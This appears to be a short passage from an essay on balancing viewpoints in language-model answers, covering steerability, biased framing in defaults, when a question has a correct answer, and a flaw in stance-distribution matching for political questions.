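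In March 2026 OpenAI said it wants models to follow applicable instructions from users and developers, even when some people disagree with the result, because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom. People can then ask for another perspective, but one-sided training can damage the steerability this relies on. An "objective" default also depends on someone's judgement of what is objective. Dierking and colleagues point out that a default can favour one side without openly taking a position, through the views it mentions and how it frames them.

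Questions with a correct answer don't need a mix of views. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. Much of the public may still reject a verifiable answer, and a target proportional to public opinion would then train the model to repeat the error as often as people make it.

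Stance-distribution matching doesn't yet guard against this. It counts a question towards the target if people at opposite ends of a dimension would tend to answer it differently. That test is reasonable for CDEval's questions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail. On a political dimension, it would also include factual questions, because people on the left and right disagree about facts as well as values. A developer would have to remove those questions another way before applying the target.
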